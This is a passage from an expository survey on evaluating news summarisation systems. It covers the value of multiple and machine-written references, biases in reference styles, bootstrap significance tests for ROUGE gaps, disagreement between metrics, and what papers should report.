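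$$\frac{b}{k}\left(1 + (k-1)\rho\right)$$

and the k references are worth as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones:

| Correlation between references | 4 references | 10 references | Unlimited references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Ten near-copies with a correlation of 0.8 are about as useful as 1.2 independent references. The four references for the Philippine Airlines articles, written by different people, each contain about 16 content units, but together they contain 35. Four rewordings of a single reference would still contain only about 16, all with the same weight.

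The guidelines given to writers affect how much references differ. In a pilot, Zhang and colleagues limited the number of sentences, and the summaries varied widely in length. With a target of about 50 words, the freelancers' summaries averaged 53. Controlling length removes a difference unrelated to the text's content. Guidelines that also prescribe content, such as which kind of fact must come first, replace some of the random variation between writers with a bias shared by the whole set. Scores become more stable, but a system that writes good summaries to a different plan loses points on every document. Such guidelines make sense if the user of the summaries wants exactly that plan.

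### Systems' own summaries as references

Louis and Nenkova looked for a cheap substitute for additional human references. They assumed that each of the 44 topics of TAC 2009 had only one human reference and ranked the 53 systems against it with ROUGE. Then they added the summaries of the three best systems to the reference set and scored everyone again. They called the added summaries *pseudomodels*. In one version, they chose the three systems with the best overall average, and in another the three best summaries of each topic. To score the chosen systems fairly, they used a leave-one-out procedure. The table compares the results with the Pyramid scores:

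| References for each topic | Topics with a significant correlation | Pairs ordered correctly within a topic | System-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human | 84% | 66.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 human, 3 best systems overall | 93% | 66.8% | 0.91 |
| 1 human, 3 best summaries per topic | 93% | 67.4% | 0.92 |
| 4 human | 95% | 70.5% | 0.92 |

Pseudomodels nearly match three more human references on the share of topics with a significant correlation, but that measure is coarse because it counts only whether a correlation passes a threshold. Pseudomodels add at most 1.3 points to the share of pairs in the right order, while human references add 4.4. This comparison slightly favours the human references, since the Pyramid scores come from the same four summaries. Against assessors' direct ratings, which involve no references, pseudomodels raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50.7% to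 51.3%, and four human references raised it to 53.0%.

When system summaries serve as references, the choice of systems matters a great deal. In earlier tests on DUC data, Louis and Nenkova used only system summaries as references and ranked the remaining systems against them. With the two best systems as references, the correlation with human scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across five tasks. With the two worst, it ranged from −0.94 to 0.45. A summary that resembles a good one is probably good, but one that differs from a bad one may be good or bad. In practice, nobody knows the best systems in advance. Louis and Nenkova picked theirs by resemblance to the one human reference, so any peculiarity of that reference also influences the choice of pseudomodels.

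They also tried doing without human references. They pooled all systems' summaries for a topic, computed how often each word occurs in the pool, and scored each summary by how closely its own word frequencies matched. The resulting system ranking correlated at 0.93 with the Pyramid ranking, as high as ROUGE did with four human references. This approach resembles the Pyramid method with systems in place of people, but people and systems can agree for different reasons. If most systems copy opening sentences, summaries that copy them score higher, and an unusually good system that does something else scores lower.

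### Rewording a single reference

A language model can also turn one human reference into many. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, call their version Div-Ref. Because a simple request to paraphrase mostly changed single words, they wrote ten instructions, for example to change the order, voice, tone or formality, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the reference once for each. This raised the average distance in meaning between two rewrites, measured with a language model, from 0.032 to 0.049. A candidate's score is the highest it gets against the original or any of the ten rewrites.

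On SummEval, the method improved the correlations with human ratings for nearly all combinations of six metrics and four qualities. Tang and colleagues examined why it works on translations, where they measured the change in the correlation for single sentences, averaged over six metrics and expressed on a 100-point scale:

| Change from one reference | Chinese to English | English to German | English to Russian |
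|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied rewrites, maximum | +2.9 | +1.9 | +3.1 |
| Ten plain paraphrases, maximum | +1.7 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Ten varied rewrites, average | −1.1 | −2.8 | +0.1 |

Variety helped in two of the three language pairs. Averaging the scores across references was worse than using a single reference in two of the pairs, which is the opposite of what usually happens with references by different people. A rewrite in another tense or tone is a less likely way to translate the source, and averaging lowers every candidate's score for not resembling it, while taking the maximum score ignores it. Tang and colleagues also removed the roughly 5% of rewrites that GPT-3.5 judged to have a different meaning, and the results barely changed. They explain that a poor rewrite rarely gives the highest score. It will do so, however, for a candidate that makes the same mistake.

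Word-matching metrics gained most from the rewrites. For Chinese-to-English translation, BLEU's correlation rose from 14.5 to 19.4, while the correlation for COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, rose from 35.6 to 36.8. This is what one would expect if rewrites mainly supply alternative wording. Because they cannot supply alternative content, ten rewrites of "the city council closed the bridge for urgent repairs" will include "shut" and "officials", but none will mention the detours. If a scraped reference contains an unsupported fact, the rewrites will usually repeat it. Tang and colleagues also warn that rewording specialist terms, such as those in finance or medicine, may introduce errors.

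### Summaries that a model writes from the source

A model that reads the source article can choose its own content. *Towards Multiple References Era* describes such a method, called LLM-Ref, which asks GPT-3.5 for many references at once and may show it a human reference as a guide. On SummEval, it produced ten references per article. The figures are Spearman correlations with ratings of single summaries:

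| Metric | Coherence, one reference | Coherence, LLM-Ref | Relevance, one reference | LLM-Ref, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.122 | 0.184 | 0.256 | 0.253 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.099 | 0.165 | 0.185 | 0.284 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.104 | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.242 |

With ten references by one model, ROUGE-2's correlation with relevance rose a lot, but ROUGE-1's did not rise. A good summary may share hardly any word pairs with one reference, so ten references give ROUGE-2 many more chances to match good content. ROUGE-1 matches single words, so it gains less from new phrasing. It does gain from references by different people, and in the *QuestEval* figures its correlation with relevance rose from 0.19 with one reference to 0.36 with eleven by people. The two papers start from different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ten summaries by one model carry less information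 about which facts matter than ten by different people.

To keep the references varied, LLM-Ref computes the BLEU score of each one against all the others and discards those that score 35 or higher. In translation, this filter raised the share of system pairs that a version of BLEU ordered correctly from 79.6% to 81.3%. With a single human reference, the share was 74.1%. But the correlation for single sentences fell slightly in all three language pairs.

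The quality of machine-written references matters. With two references from commercial translation programs, this version of BLEU had a system-level correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, compared with 0.73 for the human reference and 0.79 for two references from GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 wrote its references without the human translation in its prompt, the correlation was only 0.69, so the human translation accounted for part of the 0.79.

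A public test set may end up in a model's training data, and a model that has memorised the reference gets an inflated score. Apart from any variety they add, machine references can reduce this inflation. To simulate the problem, LLM-Ref trained a translation program on the test set itself. The program's BLEU score rose by 8.8 points against the original reference, but by only 0.3 points against several new ones. For BLEURT the inflation fell only from 2.5 points to 1.3.

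The scraped references are so weak that replacing them with even one machine summary can help. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, compared both kinds on three sets of human ratings, two from Zhang and colleagues' study and one from SummEval. These are system-level Kendall coefficients, averaged over the three sets:

| Reference | ROUGE-L, relevance | BERTScore, relevance | ROUGE-L, coherence | BERTScore, coherence |
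|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Written by Qwen1.5-72B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Written by Llama2-70B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

Two of the three sets include rated summaries by language models. References in a similar style would favour those models over older systems, as the raters did, so part of the gain in correlation could come from separating the two groups. But SummEval's rated systems are all older, and BERTScore's correlation with relevance still rose from 0.45 to more than 0.80 there. Correlations with coherence improved much less. On XSum, where the original sentences are coherent, the machine references lowered ROUGE-L's correlation with coherence from 0.68 to 0.50 or 0.37.

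### Shared styles, related models and copied errors

Each machine-made set is written by only a few models, so a model's habits recur throughout the set. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent language models with human references on five datasets and found that the models write in similar styles. Using several models instead of one may therefore add less variety than it appears to. The human references were still better on informativeness and faithfulness, while the models did better mainly on fluency and surface coherence. This conflicts with Casola and colleagues, whose raters usually scored model summaries above human ones on GUMSum, and with Zhang and colleagues, who found a tie. The human writers and the datasets differ between the studies, so there may be no general answer. But if people are still better at selecting content, machine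 references are weakest at the task for which additional references are most needed.

Training a model to follow instructions can make more of its answers valid as references but reduce their variety. Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026) built *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, a benchmark of 50 questions in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, with 18,274 machine-written reference answers. They compared models before and after this final stage of training. For the Gemma model, the estimated share of answers that were valid references rose from 16% to 30%, but the references' coverage of the wording in a separate set of answers fell from 58% to 48%. In Japanese, the estimated share of valid references rose from 52% to 68% and coverage fell from 76% to 48%, although the comparison answers there came from models without the final training. Mixing models from different developers increased coverage without increasing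 the number of references.

References may also favour the model that wrote them or related models. Xu and colleagues averaged scores over two reference writers to limit this. In their tests of small models on XSum and CNN/DailyMail, Phi-3-Mini scored higher than Llama3.2-3B with Qwen's references but lower with Llama2's. The gaps were at most 0.4 BERTScore points. It is unclear whether Llama3.2-3B's relation to Llama2 caused the reversals, because a Gemma model gained more from the switch to Llama2's references than Llama3.2-3B did.

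Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built machine references for a shared evaluation of translation systems with 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human references. Seven models translated each document, and an automatic metric that needs no reference picked one translation. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the references, so a system based on GPT-5.5 would be compared with that model's own translations on those documents. Where the metric had picked a leading model's work, human judges later rated the references about as highly as the strongest systems' translations. Where it had not, they rated them up to 17 points lower, on a scale on which the previous year's best translations averaged 94. The best references therefore came from leading models, the kind that such an evaluation most needs to judge fairly.

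Kanojia and colleagues also found that models can agree on an error. In a first version, 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations were flagged as being in the wrong language, nine of them falsely. Most were fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the target language was Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Choosing the candidate that agreed best with other leading candidates still left 87 such cases, because several models had made the same mistake. A penalty for the wrong language removed them all. In summarisation, several models could similarly misread the same sentence of an article. A language check would not catch that error, and a candidate that read the sentence correctly would lose points for disagreeing with the others.

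Loem and colleagues leave out a model's own references when scoring it, because they found that these raised its score, though they keep references by other models from the same family. But two systems are then no longer scored against the same references, so a harsh reference can lower one system's score without lowering the other's. This hardly matters with an average of 365 references per question, as in the Khmer benchmark. With three or four, one unusually harsh reference could decide which system scores higher.

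## What a score difference on a single-reference benchmark can show

Comparing two systems by their ROUGE scores on a benchmark with one reference per article is still ordinary practice. Casola and colleagues found ROUGE in 79% of the summarisation papers they examined, which date from 2023 and 2024. In a newer and larger count, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used several language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers published at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept 3,334 papers about generating text, and about 95% of those used automatic metrics. ROUGE and BERTScore dominated in summarisation. The 95% may be slightly too high, because the language models' errors were mostly overcounts when researchers checked 110 papers by hand. Yang and colleagues attribute the persistence of word-matching metrics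 partly to the datasets. When a dataset supplies one reference, word overlap gives a fast, reproducible score.

Researchers who know ROUGE's weaknesses still report it. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025), which proposes a way to control summary length, notes that ROUGE does not correlate strongly with human judgement but uses it as the primary score. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) compares models by ROUGE and BERTScore, and notes that high ROUGE scores on SAMSum, a dataset of dialogues, often came from wordy summaries.

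### A gap of 0.3 points

Suppose a paper reports a ROUGE-1 score of 44.3 for a new system and 44.0 for an older one. The invented variances from before, 0.010 for the part tied to documents and 0.015 for the part tied to references, show what this gap is worth on two test sets with one reference per article:

| Test set | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | Chance of a gap this large between systems with equal expected scores |
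|---|---|---|---|
| 100 articles | 1.58 | −2.8 to 3.4 | 85% |
| 11,490 articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.59 | 4% |

On 100 articles, a gap of 0.3 is too small to distinguish from chance. On the full CNN/DailyMail test set it is two standard errors, which just passes the usual 5% significance threshold. If the true gap were 0.3, a test at that level on the full set would detect it only about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five would take about 21,800 articles. Score differences between two versions of one program would vary less from article to article, so a gap of 0.3 between them could be clearer than the table suggests.

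With a test set this large, the main concern is systematic reference bias. If a reference has 60 words, a 0.3-point difference in recall is 0.18 words, or one extra matching word in every five or six summaries. A system could gain that much by occasionally keeping a journalist's phrase where the other system paraphrases.

### A paired bootstrap over documents

Researchers can estimate the error from their own scores instead of assuming variances. The usual method is a *paired bootstrap*:

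1. Score both systems' summaries of each article against that article's reference, and subtract one score from the other. This gives one difference per article.
2. Average the differences to get the measured gap.
3. Draw as many articles as the test set contains, at random and with repeats, and average their differences.
4. Repeat the draw, say, 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 averages. The middle 95% form a confidence interval for the gap, and the share at or below zero indicates how easily the lead could be an accident.

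Suppose system A's scores on five articles differ from system B's by +4, −3, +6, −1 and +2 points, an average lead of 1.6. We can resample the test set by drawing five articles from it with replacement. One draw might include the third article twice and omit the fourth, for an average of 3.0. Another might include the second twice and omit the third, for an average of −0.2. The average is zero or negative in 457 of the 3,125 possible draws (15%), so these five articles do not establish that A is better.

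The method is paired because it keeps the two scores for each article together. Lin's original ROUGE program also has a bootstrap, but it gives an interval for one system at a time, and comparing two such intervals loses the benefit of pairing. Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, points to simpler options for ROUGE, such as a paired t-test for a difference in mean scores or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for a difference in medians. With thousands of articles, the t-test and the bootstrap give almost the same answer. BLEU usually pools its counts over the whole test set instead of averaging article scores, so it needs a resampling method that recomputes the score for each draw.

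The bootstrap interval combines random reference error with chance variation in which articles are in the test set, without separating the two. Isolating the reference error requires articles with several references. The researcher keeps the articles and summaries fixed, draws one reference per article at random, recomputes the gap, and repeats. The variance of these gaps comes from the references alone. It is too small because the draws come from a limited pool, but multiplying it by N/(N − 1) corrects this when every article has N references.

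With the invented variances, the reference part alone gives the gap a standard deviation of 1.22 points on 100 articles and 0.11 points on 11,490. If another team wrote a new reference for every article, and we take the measured gap of 0.3 points at face value, the order of the two systems would flip with a probability of about 43% on the small test set and 3% on the large one. If the new writers had the same habits as the old ones, the new references would not reveal the bias, and neither does the bootstrap.

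Of the 2,834 papers that Grusky reviewed, only 6% mentioned a significance test or a bootstrap for their ROUGE scores.

### Whether people agree with the higher score

A significant gap means that the same system would probably get the higher ROUGE score again on similar articles with similar references. Whether readers would favour it depends on how well the metric matches human judgement, which researchers know only roughly. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) measured this uncertainty using human ratings from TAC 2008, SummEval, and REALSumm, the last of which covers 25 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles.

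One study compared several ways of computing a confidence interval for a metric's correlation with human judgments, by resampling the documents, the systems or both. To test them, the researchers split the systems and documents into halves, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation found in the other. For system-level correlations, the interval contained that value in 58 to 70% of trials when only the documents were resampled, and in 82 to 98% when both were. The choice matters because researchers want to use a metric on new systems, and the systems in a study are only a sample.

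Deutsch and colleagues resampled both systems and input documents and found that the Kendall correlation between ROUGE-2 and human ratings lay between 0.49 and 0.74 on TAC 2008 and between −0.09 and 0.84 on SummEval. These intervals mean that ROUGE-2 puts about 13 to 26% of system pairs in the wrong order on TAC 2008 and 9 to 54% on SummEval. They think the extremes are unlikely, and cite an estimate that about 37% of pairs are misordered among the best systems of TAC 2008 to 2011. They advise researchers to rely less on automatic metrics and not to discard a system merely because it fails to improve ROUGE.

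These figures cover all pairs of systems, including easy ones. For their 2022 paper, Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent summarisation papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. The near-zero correlation already mentioned comes from pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart:

| Human ratings | Kendall correlation, all pairs | Pairs less than 0.5 apart |
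|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.0 |

ROUGE and the raters agree on about 54% of the close pairs in SummEval and on half of those in REALSumm, which is the rate expected by chance. BERTScore did better, but its correlation also fell on close pairs, from 0.77 for all SummEval pairs to 0.42 for the fifth with the closest BERTScores.

ROUGE ordered these close pairs consistently. When Deutsch and colleagues ranked the systems twice, on two random draws of articles as large as the full test set, the two rankings were almost identical. Yet ROUGE's order of the close pairs had almost no relation to the raters' order, as one would expect if its remaining error is mostly systematic. The REALSumm result is especially striking because REALSumm's raters judged how much of the reference's content a summary conveys. They used the same reference as ROUGE, which should have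 helped the two to agree.

Noise in the human ratings could also explain this result. Raters had judged only 100 articles per system, and two human rankings based on different draws of articles agreed at no more than 0.8 to 0.85 over all pairs. Agreement must be lower among close pairs, and if the human order of two similar systems is mostly chance, even a perfect metric would have a correlation of about zero with it. The SummEval figure is also based on only about 24 pairs. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their result doesn't prove that a gain of 0.5 is meaningless, but it means we lack evidence that people would notice a typical published gain.

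### High-scoring summaries

Researchers test summarization metrics against human ratings from TAC. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that these ratings covered mostly mediocre summaries, while newer systems scored higher. No ratings existed for high-scoring summaries, so Peyrard checked instead whether the metrics agreed with each other on them. For the topics of TAC 2008 and 2009, a search algorithm assembled summaries from article sentences, each time trying to maximise one of five metrics. This produced about 160,000 summaries, from nearly random ones to the best the algorithm could find. Peyrard kept those that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, about 100 per topic.

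ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L ranked the old TAC summaries fairly similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.53, but on the high-scoring summaries the correlation was −0.19. The correlation between ROUGE-2 and a version of ROUGE based on word similarity fell from 0.64 to 0.02. If one metric tends to rise as another falls, reporting several metrics does not make a result more reliable, since a researcher can nearly always find one that went up.

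Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment and found another cause. They divided the range of scores for each document into a low, a middle and a top third, and measured how well the metrics agreed within each. These are the correlations between BERTScore and ROUGE-2:

| Summaries | TAC | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.70 |
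| Low third | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Middle third | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Top third | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Agreement between metrics was low in every third, with no clear trend across them. Metrics disagree about summaries with similar scores, whether those summaries are good or bad. Peyrard anticipated this objection and argued that the top range was wider than the range of the rated summaries, but comparing thirds is fairer because they have equal width.

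Bhandari and colleagues undermined a second piece of the evidence. Peyrard had taken the summaries that beat a given summary on at least one metric and calculated the share that beat it on every metric. This share shrank as the given summary got better. It shrank in the same way when Bhandari and colleagues replaced the metric scores with random numbers.

Their version is more useful for reading a benchmark, because two competing systems usually have similar scores at any level of quality. They also found that metrics agree less when more of the reference's words are absent from the article, so they urge caution on datasets such as XSum. Neither study used human ratings, so neither could show which metric was right. Deutsch and colleagues later used human ratings to address that gap for older systems. Casola and colleagues tested four language models on GUMSum and found that most metrics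 had little or no correlation with human judgments.

### References that favour the systems trained on them

A shared reference style does the most harm when one system has learned it and the other has not. Training on CNN/DailyMail rewards a system for predicting the published highlights word by word. The system learns what highlights contain, but also how long they are and how they clip their sentences. A language model that receives only an instruction to summarise writes in its own style. An invented example shows the effect. The reference is in the style of the highlights, and the ROUGE-1 F1 scores are:

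| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Reference: Bridge closed Tuesday. Repairs to last six weeks. Detour adds 20 minutes. | – |
| Trained system: Bridge closed for repairs. Work to last six weeks. | 0.67 |
| Language model: The city has shut the bridge for six weeks of repairs, and drivers face a 20-minute detour. | 0.40 |

Only the language model's summary includes the detour, but the trained system scores 27 points higher because it has learned to omit articles and auxiliary verbs.

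*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found this pattern on real news. People preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of systems trained on the benchmark, but ROUGE scored GPT-3 lower. Zhang and colleagues later got similar results from ratings of freelance and machine summaries.

Casola and colleagues took the highlights of SummEval's 100 articles, which normally serve as the benchmark's reference summaries, and scored them like a system's output against the ten crowd-written summaries. With one exception, the highlights scored below every system on the word-matching metrics. BERTScore placed them near the language models, and BLEURT placed them above all but one of the older systems but below every language model. These results show how much a score depends on whose style counts as correct. They don't prove that the highlights are bad summaries,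 since the crowd workers had habits too.

The size of the bias depends on which systems are compared. Two systems trained on the same highlights probably gain about equally from the shared style, so most of the advantage cancels in the difference between their scores. It does not cancel between a trained system and a prompted language model, or between a model tuned for short answers and one that writes at length. CNN/DailyMail is therefore a fairer test of similar systems than of different kinds of system, although similar systems also tend to have the smallest score differences.

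Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, goes further and argues that comparing a text with a human reference makes no sense if one expects the text to be better than the reference. This argument is persuasive for scraped references, which people often rate below machine summaries, but weaker for carefully written ones, which *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found more informative than the output of recent models. These references still contain evidence about which facts a competent person would select.

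### Ways around the single reference

One remedy is to collect several new references for a subset of the articles. The subset lets researchers estimate the variance from references directly, and it can reveal a bias in the original references. For each article, one computes the gap between the two systems against the original reference and subtracts the average gap against the new ones. The summaries and articles are the same in both, so the document part cancels. With m new references for each of n articles, the variance of the average difference is

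$$\frac{b}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With 100 articles, four new references for each and b = 0.015, the standard error is 1.37 points. At the $4 per summary that Zhang and colleagues paid freelancers, the references would cost $1,600. This subset could detect a bias of three points or more, which may be enough for comparing a trained system with a prompted one, but it could not check a gap of 0.3. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 points would take about 8,300 articles and $133,000. The new writers must also not share the suspected habits.

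Metrics that compare meaning are easier to adopt, and Yang and colleagues recommend them even when only one reference exists. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) tested whether other metrics correlate with human judgments better than ROUGE does. They used a *permutation test*, which randomly swaps two metrics' scores for individual summaries and counts how often a difference in correlation as large as the real one arises by chance. BERTScore and the question-based QAEval beat ROUGE in some settings, but no metric consistently beat all the ROUGE variants. With a single reference, all these metrics still depend on one writer's choice of facts.

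Scoring without references now usually means using a language model as a judge. Yang and colleagues found such judges in fewer than 1% of the papers they examined from before 2023. Among those from 2025, 46% used a judge and 43% used human evaluation. The main weakness of this approach is the judges' reliability. Of 679 papers that used a judge, only 254 compared it with human judgements. In a hand-checked sample of these comparisons, judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. Reiter likewise observes that judges work well for some tasks and not others, and that many researchers don't check whether theirs does.

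Asking people which summary they prefer answers the question most directly, but it can take many judgements. Suppose people compare one pair of summaries per article. If they truly prefer system A 60% of the time, it takes about 100 comparisons to bring the margin of error down to 10 percentage points, which is A's lead over an even split. If they prefer it 52% of the time, the lead is only 2 points, and matching it takes about 2,400 comparisons.

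Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe the trade-off as one between bias and variance. Human judgements are right on average but vary a lot, while metrics vary little but are biased. In machine translation, they found that metrics predicted the better system more accurately than people when there were few human judgements or the systems were close in quality. This seems to contradict the near-zero correlations that Deutsch and colleagues report for close pairs of summarisation systems. Part of the explanation may be that Wei and Jia corrected for noise in the human labels, while Deutsch and colleagues did not. Metrics are also probably less biased in translation, where the source sentence fixes the content. It is therefore uncertain whether Wei and Jia's result holds for summaries, but it is a good reason not to replace 11,490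 automatic scores with 50 human ratings.

Human judgements help only if they focus on the comparison at issue. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) suggest asking people to compare similar systems directly, instead of rating many systems of very different quality. The choice of judges also matters. Reiter warns that crowd workers may use language models to do the task, and reports a shift towards using knowledgeable people to mark specific errors in a text.

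### What a paper should report

Published scores are often not comparable, even before considering statistical uncertainty. Grusky lists ROUGE-1 scores on CNN/DailyMail of 44.17 for PEGASUS and 44.16 for BART, two systems from 2020, as reported in their own papers. PEGASUS's developers reduced words to their stems before matching and BART's did not, a choice that changes a simple baseline's score by 1.7 points. Grusky also scored the first three sentences of each article with a faulty package and carefully chosen options, which raised their ROUGE-1 score from 40.3 to 73.9. The best real system on the list scored 47.8.

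A reader could judge a gap on a single-reference benchmark from the following information:

- The gap itself with a confidence interval from a paired test, and the number of articles. In the example, this would be 0.3 points, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.59 on 11,490 articles.
- The number of references per article, who wrote them and for what purpose, and the rule for combining them if there are several.
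- The ROUGE software, its version and its settings. For ROUGE-L these include how the program splits sentences, since omitting the split lowered the baseline's score by 11 points.
- Both systems' summaries, scored again with the same software. Other researchers can then rescore them with new references or a better metric.
- The average length of each system's summaries.
- Whether either system trained on references from the same source as the test set.
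- The quality that each metric stands for. In a sample of 50 papers that Yang and colleagues checked by hand, only 6% stated this for every metric.

Researchers need to compute the confidence interval as carefully as the score. Grusky found that one popular package computes individual ROUGE scores correctly but adds random noise to the overall scores when it bootstraps, and that another, distributed by Google, gives different bootstrap results on each run. Researchers can avoid both problems by saving each article's score and resampling those scores themselves with a fixed random seed.

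Authors should also choose their metric before they see the results. Graham counted 192 variants of ROUGE, which combine eight ways of counting matches, optional stemming, optional removal of function words, three kinds of score (precision, recall or F1) and either the mean or the median. On DUC 2004, their correlations with human assessments ranged from 0.29 to 0.79. When Graham rescored a published comparison of leading systems with variants that had higher correlations, the rescoring led to different conclusions about which systems were better. A team that tries several variants and reports the most favourable one can often find a small gain, and the confidence interval for that variant doesn't account for the others.
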